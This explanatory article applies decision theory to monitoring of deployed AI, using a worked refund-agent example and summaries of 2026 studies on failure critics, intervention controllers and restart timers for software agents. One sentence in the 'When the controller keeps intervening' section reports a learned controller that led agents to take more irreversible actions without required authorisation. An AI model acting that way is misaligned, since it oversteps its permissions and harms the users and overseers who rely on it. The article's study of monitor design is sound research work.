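# Signals that change decisions: how test and monitoring results lead to action in deployed AI

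## Informative signals and signals that change a decision

Organisations that build or run AI systems monitor them through test scores from before release, alarms during use, charts of error rates over months, and reports from users. Any such output that bears on the state of an AI system or its users is a signal. In decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, a signal's value depends on how well it predicts trouble, and also on what the person reading it can do, the drawbacks of each option, and how bad the trouble would be.

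A signal is informative if its reading changes the probability of something one cares about. An informative signal may still not change any decision. Suppose a weekly chart shows the operator of a customer-service chatbot that the share of answers with a mistake in them has probably risen from 2% to 3%. If the only available remedy is to withdraw the product, and that would make sense only above 10%, the operator should keep it running, as they would have done without the chart.

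A decision-changing signal has at least one possible reading that would make the best available action different from what one would do without the signal. A signal meets this definition even if that reading never occurs. A smoke detector that has stayed silent for ten years has been a decision-changing signal throughout, because an alarm at any time would have meant that everyone should leave the building.

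### The value of information

Decision value is the expected gain from choosing actions with the signal rather than without it; the usual name for it in the literature is the value of information. Write s for the unknown state of the world (say, an answer is right or wrong), a for an action, v for the signal's reading, and u(a, s) for the utility, meaning how good the result is when one takes action a and the state turns out to be s. Then:

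decision value = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | v ) ] − max_a E( u(a, s) )

E stands for a probability-weighted average and max_a for the best choice of action. The term after the minus sign is the expected result for someone with no signal, who knows only how common each state is and must pick the same action in every case. The term before it is the expected result for someone who sees the reading, revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule and picks the best action for that reading, averaged over all possible readings. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use this formula in *Explanations are a Means to an End* to value explanations of model outputs, such as highlights on the words that drove a prediction.

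For an ideal user the difference cannot be negative, because the user can always ignore the signal and do what they would have done without it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason, writing the same quantity in losses instead of utilities. Even an informative signal has a value of exactly zero when the same action is best at every reading.

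The idea is much older than current AI. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied when one experiment is more informative than another, where an experiment is any procedure whose outcome depends on the unknown state. Following a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, he called one experiment more informative than a second if, for every decision problem, any expected losses attainable with the second are also attainable with the first. An experiment meets this condition if adding noise to its results can simulate the results of the other. Because the condition covers every decision problem, many pairs of signals fail it in both directions, with each signal better for some users. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that when there are only two possible states, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, which for a monitor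 are false alarms and missed problems.

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, measured the value of information in money in a 1966 paper on information value theory. He was unhappy with attempts to apply Shannon's theory of communication to decisions, because in that theory losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper carry the same amount of information if they are equally probable. Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract, unsure of both its costs and its rivals' lowest bid. The range of uncertainty about the rival bid was twice as wide as the range for the costs, but learning the rival bid was worth 27 times as much, because the company could use it to control whether it won the contract. He also treated the value of perfect information as an upper limit on what any test could be worth.

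### The action threshold

When the choice is between acting and leaving a case alone, the formula reduces to comparing the probability of a problem, p, with a threshold. Suppose acting costs C, an unaddressed problem causes a loss of L, and acting always prevents the whole loss. The average loss from leaving the case alone is then p × L, so acting is better when p is greater than C / L, the action threshold. This threshold doesn't depend on the monitor, so an organisation can, and probably should, calculate it before looking at any scores.

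The ratio takes a different form when the stakes are different. Guo and colleagues give the example of a physician deciding whether to do a biopsy. The utility is 1 if the biopsy finds disease, 0 if the biopsied patient is healthy, and a fixed number between 0 and 1 if there is no biopsy. The expected utility of a biopsy is then the probability of disease, so the threshold for doing one is the fixed number.

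The simple ratio also assumes that acting averts the whole loss. If acting averts only half of it, the threshold doubles. If acting sometimes makes things worse, one has to estimate the intervention advantage, which is the expected result of intervening minus the expected result of letting the system continue.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a software agent decides 10,000 refund requests a day and gets 100 of them (1%) wrong. A monitor flags 90% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the 9,900 right ones. Each human review costs $4 and always catches any error.

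The 1% is the base rate, which is how common wrong decisions are before anyone reads a signal. The 5% is the false-alarm rate, the share of right decisions that the monitor flags. Here the monitor flags 90 wrong decisions and 495 right ones, so only 15.4% of its 585 flags are correct, although people often take a 5% false-alarm rate to mean that 95% are. Right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so 5% of the right decisions is far more than 90% of the wrong ones. Among the 9,415 unflagged decisions, 10 are wrong, or about 0.1%.

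Each flag therefore raises the estimated probability of an error roughly fifteenfold, so it is clearly informative. Its decision value depends on how much a wrong refund costs.

| Loss per wrong refund | Action threshold | Best policy without the monitor | Best policy with the monitor | Decision value per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | 20% | Review nothing | Review nothing | $0 |
| $60 | 6.7% | Review nothing | Review the flagged cases | $3,060 |
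| $500 | 0.8% | Review everything | Review the flagged cases | $32,660 |

At $20 the threshold is 20%, and even a flagged case is below it. Reviewing all 585 flags would cost $2,340 and save only $1,800. The flag never changes the decision, because the operator should leave every case alone with or without it.

If a missed error costs $60, the threshold for review drops to 6.7%, which is above the base rate but below the 15.4% error rate among flagged cases. Without the monitor, the operator still reviews nothing and loses $6,000 a day. With it, the operator spends $2,340 a day on reviews and loses $600 to the 10 missed errors, for a total of $2,940, or $3,060 less.

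When a missed error costs $500, the review threshold is 0.8%. This is below the base rate, so an operator with no monitor should review all 10,000 decisions, at a cost of $40,000. A monitor saves this operator $32,660 by showing which 9,415 cases can go unreviewed. The remaining costs are $2,340 for reviews and $5,000 for missed errors.

An operator needs only a rough estimate of the loss from a wrong refund, such as "somewhere between $50 and $1,000", to know that the monitor matters. Below $26 per wrong refund, reviewing even a flagged case costs more than it saves on average, so the operator reviews nothing. Above $3,766, even an unflagged case is worth reviewing, so the operator reviews everything. The monitor's decision value is zero in both ranges. It peaks at a loss of $400, where the threshold equals the base rate and, without a monitor, reviewing every case would be as good as reviewing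 none.

Whether a signal is worth acting on also depends on the base rate of errors. Suppose an update to the agent triples its error rate to 3%, while the monitor performs as before. The monitor now raises 755 flags, of which 270, or 36%, are correct. At $20 per wrong refund, this is above the 20% threshold, and the signal, which was worth nothing last week, is now worth $2,380 a day. The number of flags may also inform a different decision. A jump from 585 to 755 could justify rolling back the update even if the operator never opens a flagged case. So it makes little sense to call a signal useful or useless without saying which decision it is for.

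### Why accuracy measures do not settle the matter

Developers usually report a monitor's quality as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. The refund monitor's AUROC is 0.925 in every row of the table. AUROC doesn't take into account the base rate, the cost of a review, or the loss from an error, so a monitor worth nothing can have the same AUROC as one worth $32,660 a day.

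AUROC can even rank two monitors in the wrong order. Suppose a second invented monitor flags 70% of wrong refunds and 1% of right ones. Its AUROC is lower, at 0.845, but it raises only 169 flags a day and 41% of them are correct, enough to clear the 20% threshold. If a wrong refund costs $20, the second monitor is worth $724 a day and the first is worth nothing. At $60, the second is still ahead, $3,524 to $3,060. At $500, the first is ahead by more than $8,000 a day because it misses only 10 wrong refunds a day, while the second misses 30. Which monitor is better therefore depends on what a mistake costs, which illustrates Blackwell's point that some pairs of experiments have no ranking.

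A monitor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the cases it scores at 20% turn out bad. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score were divided by ten, the AUROC would stay the same, but an operator who compares the scores with a fixed threshold would stop acting on cases that need action.

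Calibration alone isn't enough either. If 1% of refunds are errors, a monitor that assigns every refund a 1% probability of error is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it never distinguishes one refund from another. To be useful for a decision, probabilities must be roughly right near the threshold and fall on both sides of it. Errors in probabilities far from the threshold matter little. An operator whose threshold is 6.7% would make the same decision at 40% as at 60%.

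Testing monitors one at a time doesn't show how useful their signals are together. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects 0.1% of patients, with a doctor and an AI system who each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm on 1% of healthy patients. One flag from either of them implies only a 6.5% chance of disease, but two flags imply 83.1% if they draw on independent evidence. If treatment makes sense only when the chance of disease is at least, say, 50%, either signal on its own has no value for the decision, though the pair may be very useful. If both read the same X-ray, however, the AI system might be excellent on its own and still add almost nothing to what the doctor already knows. A company adding a second monitor should therefore consider how much it adds to the first, which depends on how much their evidence overlaps.

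### What people actually gain

All of this assumes that the user knows the probabilities and acts on them correctly. Realised value is the gain actually obtained, given how people or software respond to the signal, and it can be negative. In the $20 version of the refund example, suppose the monitor's dashboard labels each flagged case "30% likely to be wrong" when the true figure is 15.4%. A reviewer who trusts the label sees that 30% is above the 20% threshold and reviews all 585 flags. This loses the company $540 a day, so it would do better with the dashboard switched off.

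Amin and colleagues prove a general version of this for a family of loss functions that includes squared error. A person's actual gain from an AI signal equals the value it would add for an ideal user, minus a penalty for how far the person's decisions depart from the ideal ones. If the penalty exceeds that value, the person does worse with the signal than without it. They study correlation neglect most closely, a mistake in which people treat two sources as independent although both rest on the same evidence. In the disease example, a doctor who treats two flags based on one X-ray as independent will put the probability of disease at 83% when it may be close to 6.5%. In such a case, hiding the AI's signal would be the better policy even though the signal is informative.

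There is some experimental evidence that explaining an AI system's output can either raise or lower the accuracy of people's decisions. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier studies in which people judged texts with an AI system's help, comparing accuracy with and without explanations. When people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews, highlighting the words that influenced the model's output raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. When people judged whether beer reviews were positive, explanations of both possible answers lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and the confidence interval excluded zero.

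In the hotel study, highlighting randomly chosen words raised accuracy by 7 points, even though random highlights carry no information about the review. The gain presumably came from something else, such as closer reading, so a signal's realised value may not show that the signal is informative.

These explanations were computed from the text and the model's prediction, so they could add nothing for an ideal reader who already had both, as Guo and colleagues prove from Blackwell's theory. The same is true of a dashboard that summarises logs its reader already has. Any benefit comes from helping real readers, who can't take in a thousand lines of log. That is a good reason to build a dashboard, but only a trial with real readers can show whether it works.

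More often, the realised value is positive but well below the available value. In another of their tests, a language model standing in for a human auditor had to tell whether a model's training data had included toxic comments, using a list of that model's most important internal features. Nearly all of the usable information was in the top three features. The simulated auditor gained 2 points of accuracy from three features and 4 from five, far less than an ideal reader could have gained. This is weak evidence about human auditors, but the gap between realised and available value is still worth measuring because it shows whether the signal is poor or a good signal is being used poorly.

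### Two failures that look alike

Suppose two companies run the refund agent with the same monitor. Both chart the flagged cases, but neither reviews any of them. At the first, a wrong refund costs $20, and its staff are right to do nothing. If the company is making a mistake, it is paying for a signal with no decision value. It could look for a more precise monitor or a cheaper form of review, but telling staff to take the flags seriously would make things worse.

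At the second company, a wrong refund costs $60, and ignoring the flags loses $3,060 a day. The signal is good, but the organisation has failed to use it. The flags may go to someone who can't hold a payment, or staff may have seen so many false alarms that they no longer look (known as alert fatigue). A better monitor might not help. Partial failures are also common. A team with time for only 200 of the 585 reviews would save about $1,046 of the $3,060.

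*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the second failure from the side of the people involved. It separates monitoring, the ongoing observation of a system against benchmarks such as performance thresholds, from intervening, the action someone takes when monitoring reveals a risk. To intervene, people need to understand that action is due and have enough control to carry it out. The paper argues that an organisation has to assign people to oversight and train them. Otherwise, overseers can be responsible for preventing harm without having the means to prevent it, which creates an illusion of control.

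They also distinguish oversight by its timing. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report must act before anyone treats the patient, while a designer who watches for drift across many patients may have weeks. A signal that arrives too late for the radiologist can therefore still be useful to the designer.

Five questions are enough to tell the two failures apart in a given case:

1. Which decision did the signal serve?
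2. Which actions were available?
3. At what reading was action due?
4. Who had the authority to act?
5. By when did they have to act?

The decision, the available actions and the threshold for acting determine whether a signal has decision value, while authority and the deadline determine whether anyone can act on it in time. For the refund agent, where each error costs $60, the decision is whether to hold a payment for review or let it go. Holding is justified once the probability of error reaches 6.7%, and every flagged case exceeds that. Someone with the authority to stop a payment must act before the deadline, which is when the money leaves the account. If payments go out at midnight and reviewers open the flags at nine the next morning, the monitor's realised value is zero, even though its error rates are unchanged.

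## Failure alarms for software agents

A software agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing an action, such as a web search or a file edit, and reading the result before choosing the next. A run can go wrong early and still use up its whole budget, so some developers add a failure alarm, a second model that reads the run so far and estimates how likely it is to fail. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, other software intervenes.

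The response to these failure alarms is automatic, so nobody has to notice them, believe them or find time for them. An accurate alarm can still leave the agent performing worse, and the reason can't be that an organisation ignored it. Three preprints from 2026 examine how this can happen.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic of other agents' runs. They used 7,636 steps from past runs, each labeled by whether the run ended in success. On tasks not included in its training data, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

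Whenever the critic estimated the probability of failure at above 60%, the software responded in one of two ways. Rollback undid the agent's last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. Append let the action stand but added a prediction of failure and a request to reconsider. Each run allowed 15 actions and three interventions, so any help had to come before the agent gave its final answer or ran out of actions.

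The researchers tested this with agents built from three language models on three benchmarks. HotPotQA contains questions that require facts from several sources. GAIA consists of tasks for a general assistant with web access and other tools, and ALFWorld simulates a household where the agent must find and move objects. The researchers ran each agent first alone, then with rollback and with append, and they tested both responses with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones.

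| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success alone | Success with the critic (range over four settings) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
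| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA, the critic lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score by about 26 points in the best of the four settings, and GLM-4.7's by between 0 and 4 points on the same questions. The only gain distinguishable from noise was 2.8 points for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld (p = 0.014), which is smaller than the 4-point change the experiment could reliably detect. Vasudev and colleagues treat it only as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size. They also write that no intervention hurt performance on ALFWorld, which slightly overstates the result, since GLM-4.7 lost 1.3 points in one setting.

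### Recoveries and disruptions

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, which Vasudev and colleagues call a recovery, or spoil a run that would have succeeded, a disruption. Comparing each task with and without the critic gives a count of both. For Qwen-3-8B on one set of 100 HotPotQA runs, the counts were:

| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
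| **Fails alone** | 35 | 7 (recoveries) |
| **Succeeds alone** | 11 (disruptions) | 47 |

Seven recoveries minus 11 disruptions is a net loss of four tasks, or 4 points.

To turn this into a general rule, let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails alone, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues (the recovery rate), and d the share of the successes that it spoils (the disruption rate). Out of N tasks, the agent fails N·p alone, so there are N·p·r recoveries. It succeeds on N·(1 − p), so there are N·(1 − p)·d disruptions. Subtracting one from the other and dividing by N gives:

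change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The change is positive when p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p·(r + d) > d, and so:

p > d / (r + d)

In the example, the failure rate p is 42%, r is 7/42 (17%), and d is 11/58 (19%). The threshold is 53%, so the agent fails too rarely for the critic to help. Like the refund threshold, this is an action threshold, but a developer uses it only once, to decide whether to switch the critic on at all.

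Vasudev and colleagues say that the rule correctly predicts the direction of the effect in all their experiments. But if r and d come from the same runs as the change in success, the rule only restates the count and can't be wrong. It makes a prediction only when someone measures r and d first and then runs other tasks.

Some of the published counts also conflict with the success rates. An appendix lists 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM-4.7 across HotPotQA and GAIA combined, which would be a clear gain, but the model's success rate rose on neither benchmark. The success rates are probably the more reliable evidence.

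### Where the harm came from

False alarms caused part of the trouble. In the set of 100 HotPotQA runs above, the critic intervened at least three times in 78 runs, although the agent would have failed only 42 tasks alone. At least 36 of those 78 runs were therefore on tasks that the agent would have solved. A critic with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Raising the alarm level from 60% to 70% helped, but Qwen-3-8B still did 3 points worse than with no critic, and every other level the researchers tried gave worse results.

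Choosing more accurately when to intervene would not have helped much either. Qwen-3-8B solved 49% of the questions when the software intervened at random steps, as often as the critic would have, compared with 51% when the critic chose the steps and 57% with no interventions. The researchers also estimated that a perfect critic, intervening only on runs that were going to fail, would raise HotPotQA success by 4 to 8 points, depending on the model, because most failing runs still failed even when the critic flagged them correctly.

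All the disruptions the researchers examined came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had a correct answer. In one case, the question was which star of the sitcom "Roseanne" appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the right name, Laurie Metcalf, at its first step. The critic interrupted, and the agent started a search, which set off another alarm. The agent then ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of HotPotQA runs that ended with no answer rose from 3% to 46%.

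Vasudev and colleagues recommend forbidding early interventions for agents that usually succeed. An agent that nearly always fails has little to lose from an early interruption, and on ALFWorld, delaying the critic until later in the run eliminated Qwen-3-8B's gain.

A developer with spare computing power could instead let the agent finish two runs without interruption and pick the better one. Always picking the better run would add 7 to 11 points on HotPotQA, but it is difficult to tell which run is better. When the two runs disagreed, the critic scored the right one higher in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B, too few cases to tell whether its scores help.

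### The 50-task pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching a critic on, with the agent attempting each task both with and without it. In their pilot of Qwen-3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the agent failed 89% of the tasks without the critic. The critic turned 12% of those failures into successes and 56% of the successes into failures. At these rates, the critic should help only if the agent's failure rate without it is above 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. Since 89% is higher, the predicted gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points.

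In the full run of 202 tasks, the formula correctly predicted a gain but overestimated its size. The agent alone succeeded on 5.8% of tasks, compared with 10.7% in the pilot. With this higher failure rate and the same r and d, the formula predicts a gain of 8 points. Rollback gained 1 to 2 points, and the best setting, append with raw probabilities, gained 2.8. The true recovery rate must have been lower than the pilot suggested, because a rate of 12% would have produced a gain of more than 5 points even if rollback had turned every success into a failure.

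This is unsurprising given the pilot's numbers. Its percentages match 150 paired runs (50 tasks, three times each), with 16 recoveries among 134 failures and 9 disruptions among 16 successes. The disruption rate is very rough because it rests on only 16 successes. If recoveries and disruptions were equally likely, a split at least as favourable as 16 to 9 would still occur about 11% of the time.

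A pilot of 50 tasks is therefore good at catching large losses like MiniMax-M2.1's, which would show up as about 13 fewer successes, but poor at settling close calls. Vasudev and colleagues warn against applying r and d from one kind of task to another, which they did not test. Repeating the pilot after every agent upgrade also seems wise. With the pilot's r and d, if the agent improved until it failed only 75% of its tasks, the critic that used to help would make the agent lose 5 points.

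### Two runs with the same risk

A pilot tells a developer whether interventions help on average. It doesn't say which runs to interrupt, and a failure probability may be the wrong guide to that. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, base the choice on intervention advantage instead:

advantage of intervention i = Q(i, h) − Q(continue, h)

Here h is the run so far, and Q is the expected utility of taking an action at that point, including its costs. A failure probability describes only what happens if the agent continues, not what the intervention would achieve.

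A rule that uses only the risk of failure must treat two runs with the same risk alike, even when they need different responses. Suppose two household runs each have an 82% risk of failure, and the software can let the agent continue, hand the task to a stronger model, or quit. In run A, the agent is searching the wrong cupboards, and the stronger model could still finish the job. In run B, the agent has done something irreversible, so no model can finish it. Suppose success scores 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and a handoff subtracts 0.05. Handing off then scores 0.95 in run A and −1.05 in run B, so the software should hand off run A and quit run B.

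Calibration cannot help here. It might change both 82% scores to 65%, which may be more accurate, but the runs would still share a score. More generally, a correction that always maps higher scores to higher scores keeps the runs in the same order, so any split a threshold could make afterwards was already possible before. Calibration does matter to an operator whose threshold is based on costs and stays fixed, as in the refund example. Zhang and colleagues instead consider a developer who can choose a new threshold after each correction and therefore doesn't get this benefit.

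Measuring advantage requires knowing what each action would have led to from the same point, but an ordinary log records only the action taken. Zhang and colleagues therefore replayed an agent's run up to a chosen step, checked that the replay matched the original, and then branched, carrying out every available action (continue, intervene and quit) from there. The branch with the best result shows what the controller, the software that chooses the action, should have done. The controller's regret is how far the result of its chosen action fell short of that best result, averaged over many such points. Branching is needed only in development, and in use the controller chooses using only the run so far.

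The outcome of a single trial of each branch could be due to luck, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the continue and intervene branches five times at 72 points in ALFWorld. The best action changed at only three of those points.

### Changing what the monitor learns

Zhang and colleagues used the branches to train several monitors that differed only in what they learned to predict. They all used the same 26 simple features of an ALFWorld run, such as the step number, the type of action and the agent's stated confidence. The same kind of rule, with two thresholds, then turned each prediction into a decision to continue, hand off or quit. The last monitor in the table predicts two quantities and needed a slightly different rule.

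| What the monitor learned to predict | Regret |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 |
| Advantage of handing off over continuing | 0.152 |
| Whether the handoff succeeds | 0.124 |
| Utility of handing off | 0.094 |
| Utility of continuing and utility of handing off | 0.069 |

Switching the target from failure to the utility of handing off cut regret from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where a success and a failure are 2 apart. Using the advantage of handing off over continuing as the target did slightly worse, probably because quitting is also an option. If continuing is worth −1 and handing off −0.5, handing off has a positive advantage, but quitting is better than either.

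The branches also show why failure risk did so badly. Handing off was the best action at 46% of points with a failure score above 0.7, and quitting was best at 48%, with the two kinds of points mixed all along the scale. Calibrating the agent's stated confidence cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret from using it to choose actions stayed at 0.318.

The gap between 0.51 and 0.09 somewhat overstates the weakness of failure scores. Each run had only 4 to 20 points for choosing thresholds, so the choice depended heavily on chance. In a related comparison, the failure score's regret fell from 0.506 to 0.275 when the thresholds and the order of actions were chosen using the test answers. A single score trained on intervention outcomes reached 0.229 without using those answers. Badly placed thresholds may therefore explain much of the reported loss, but not all of it.

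These results also used an oracle expert, ALFWorld's built-in planner, which solves the task whenever it can still find a plan and has enough steps left. When Zhang and colleagues made the planner take random wrong actions up to 40% of the time, monitors trained on intervention outcomes still beat the failure score. When they let the planner act for only two or three steps and then stopped the run, only the monitor that predicted both utilities, instead of making a single prediction, still beat it.

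### The online test

Zhang and colleagues then tested a realistic handoff on 300 new ALFWorld tasks. After each step, a controller decided whether the small agent should continue, quit, or hand the rest of the task to GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. They compared a controller trained on the outcomes of all three actions with one that acted on failure risk.

| Policy | Handed off | Succeeded | Failed | Average utility |
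| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never intervene | 0% | 24% | 76% | −0.719 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | 60% | −0.391 |
| Act on failure risk | 48% | 37% | 36% | −0.146 |
| Act on predicted outcomes | 35% | 45% | 27% | 0.020 |
| Quit at the first decision | 0% | 0% | 0% | −0.010 |

The controller trained on outcomes handed off less often and succeeded more often. It also beat handing off every task, because GPT-5.4 failed most of the tasks it received and the small agent could finish some of them alone.

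In the bottom row, the best controller scored only 0.03 more than quitting every task immediately. This small margin depends heavily on the scoring, which penalizes a failure as much as it rewards a success. If a failure were penalized no more than quitting, the same episodes would give the best controller about 0.29, and quitting immediately would still score −0.01. The harsher scoring is probably more realistic for an agent that books flights, since a wrong booking is much worse than none. Zhang and colleagues note that they can't tell how much of the gain came from better handoffs and how much from quitting at better moments.

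The gains were smaller on other benchmarks. Regret fell by 0.076 on ScienceWorld, a simulation of simple science experiments. It fell by 0.029 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 0.019 on HotPotQA, where the interval included zero. On the last two, the intervention only asked the same model to check its answer with a tool, so there may have been little to gain.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the check with an imaginary one that always gave the right answer. The advantage over failure scores grew from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K but barely changed on HotPotQA. Their analysis of the imaginary check also shows that a failure alarm is enough when an intervention always works, because the intervention's value is then the same everywhere and the decision depends only on the probability of failure. With the costs they used, the software should check the answer whenever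 the risk of failure is above 1 in 15.

### When the controller keeps intervening

Branching usually tests one intervention and then lets the agent carry on as before, but a deployed controller may intervene again at later steps. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, encountered this problem with ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools on behalf of a user. They branched at 1,036 points and tried up to four kinds of action at each: ask the user, search, make a reversible change, or make an irreversible one. A controller trained on the results chose better actions than one that learned only to predict outcomes, at least when Liu and colleagues scored single choices on recorded branches.

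In full runs, the same controller took over at 93% of decision points and lowered the benchmark score by 0.07 compared with the agent alone. Liu and colleagues then added a rule that permanently returned control to the agent once the controller had made the same choice three times in a row. Interventions fell to 23% of decision points, and the score rose to 0.03 above that of the agent alone. The researchers could not show that the learned choices did better than a fixed schedule of interventions at a similar rate, so the improvement may have come more from intervening less often than from what the controller had learned.

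Their training labels were also much noisier than those from ALFWorld. When they repeated the labelling three times, the best action changed at 345 of 725 points. Although the score improved, the controller led to more irreversible actions without the required authorisation.

### Fixed accuracy, different results

Suppose the only possible response to an alarm is to abandon the run and start again with whatever budget is left. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, derive the exact effect of doing so. Let q be the chance that the current run would succeed if left alone, and w the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed with the remaining budget. The alarm sounds on a share t of the runs that would fail and a share f of those that would succeed, so f is the false-alarm rate. Then:

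change in success = (1 − q)·t·w − q·f·(1 − w)

The first term covers failing runs that the alarm catches and that succeed after a restart. The second covers good runs that the alarm interrupts and that fail after a restart. This is the earlier formula for recoveries and disruptions, with r written as t·w and d as f·(1 − w). A monitor's error rates determine t and f, but w depends on the agent, the task and the budget.

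Jain and Vedam consider a monitor that catches 90% of failures and has a 10% false-alarm rate, on tasks where half the runs would succeed. The monitor is right 90% of the time, but its benefit depends on w, the chance that a restarted run succeeds. Restarting every flagged run changes the overall success rate by 0.5·w − 0.05. This is a loss of 5 percentage points if restarts never work, no change at w = 10%, and a gain of 35 points at w = 80%.

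The monitor accounts for only part of the 35-point gain. If a fresh attempt succeeds 80% of the time and the current runs succeed only 50% of the time, the developer could gain 30 points without a monitor by restarting every run. The alarm's decision value is how much it improves on the better of two policies, restarting every run or restarting none.

| Chance that a restart succeeds | Gain from obeying the alarm | Gain from restarting every run | Decision value of the alarm |
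| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −5 points | −50 points | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | −40 points | 0 |
| 50% | +20 points | 0 | 20 points |
| 80% | +35 points | +30 points | 5 points |
| 100% | +45 points | +50 points | 0 |

Like the refund monitor, the alarm is most useful when the two blanket policies are about equally good, and it has no value when one is far better than the other. The formula assumes that restarts are independent of the current run and that monitoring uses none of the budget.

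### Too little evidence to choose

Jain and Vedam tested restarts by running coding agents on 19 issues from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A timer replaced the alarm in their main comparison, and they did not train a monitor. Each agent had 30 model calls in total, and if it had not solved the issue after 16, it started again with the remaining 14.

On the first seven issues, the timer raised the success rate of an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna by 2.29 points, from 82.9% to 85.1%. With DeepSeek V4 Flash on the same issues, success fell from 68.6% to 26.3%. DeepSeek usually needed more than 16 calls to finish, so the timer discarded runs that were about to succeed and left too little budget to repeat them.

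Even the small gain with Luna rests on a single run. At call 16, only one remaining run was on an issue where a restart could be expected to help. Luna failed that run but solved the same issue quickly in the other four. A restart would have a four-in-five chance of rescuing that run, which was one of five on one of seven issues, so the expected gain is 2.29 points. On 12 further issues, the timer made no difference on the seven easy ones and lost 4 points on the five hard ones.

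Jain and Vedam then asked whether such data could justify a decision for any single issue. Their audit covers 26 combinations of issue and model at six moments in a run, or 156 comparisons. In 103 of these, at least one run was still active and unsolved. For each, they calculated a range of plausible success rates for continuing and another for restarting, wide enough that all the ranges should be correct at once 95% of the time. The audit recommends restarting if the restart range lies entirely above the continue range and continuing if it lies entirely below. If the ranges overlap, it makes no recommendation.

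The rule abstained in all 103 comparisons, which was inevitable given the sample size. Each side had at most five attempts. Even if all five restarts had succeeded and all five continued runs had failed, the ranges for their success rates would have been roughly 15–100% and 0–85%, which overlap. A contrast that stark would have needed 14 attempts on each side to pass. Jain and Vedam say that five attempts are too few for a rule this strict, and that pooling data across issues could help but would require extra assumptions.

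Abstaining is still better than making a false recommendation. A team that looked only at the first seven issues might have shipped the 16-call timer based on one run, then lost 42 points after switching to a cheaper model. But the team still has to choose what to do when the audit abstains, and it should not assume that letting runs continue has been proven better. If a wrong restart does little harm, a strict standard of proof may do more harm than it prevents.

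Another experiment by Jain and Vedam shows how an intervention can improve a signal without fixing the problem. On four hard issues, agents often stopped after three badly formatted replies in a row. Jain and Vedam tried clearing the conversation at that point while keeping the agent's edits. The share of runs ending in a format error fell from 90% to zero, but none of the 20 treated runs solved its issue, compared with 1 of 20 untreated runs. The average cost rose by 57%.

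### Better responses to the same alarm

Most of these interventions are crude: an undo, a one-line warning, or a restart from nothing. Some evidence suggests that a more careful response to the same alarm might work better. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor to stop coding agents that seemed likely to fail on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark the SymPy issues come from. With a restart from scratch, an agent using Qwen3.6-27B had a success rate of 66.8%, about the same as its 66.6% without the monitor. When the new attempt could inspect and reuse the old run's edits, the rate rose to 71.8%. The negative results with undos and clean restarts are therefore not enough reason for developers to give up on monitoring.

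It is also unclear how far these numbers apply outside benchmarks. Most come from small or mid-sized models tested on household simulations, quiz questions and issues from a single code library, with a program to check each answer. Researchers measure recoveries, disruptions and advantage by running the same benchmark task twice or rewinding it to an exact point. An agent that has emailed a customer can't take the email back, and nobody can replay the customer's reaction. A company would probably have to build a simulated copy of its own tasks, or switch interventions on for a random half of its runs and compare the results.

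Such a comparison should count only alarms that come early enough to change something. *Learn then Bet* (2026) applies this standard to a monitor that saves computation by stopping agents that are failing. An alarm counts as an intervention only if it prevents a later model call. In five of the 180 training runs, the evidence of failure crossed the alarm level only after the agent had made its last call, too late to save any computation.

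## Robot alarms and the time left to act

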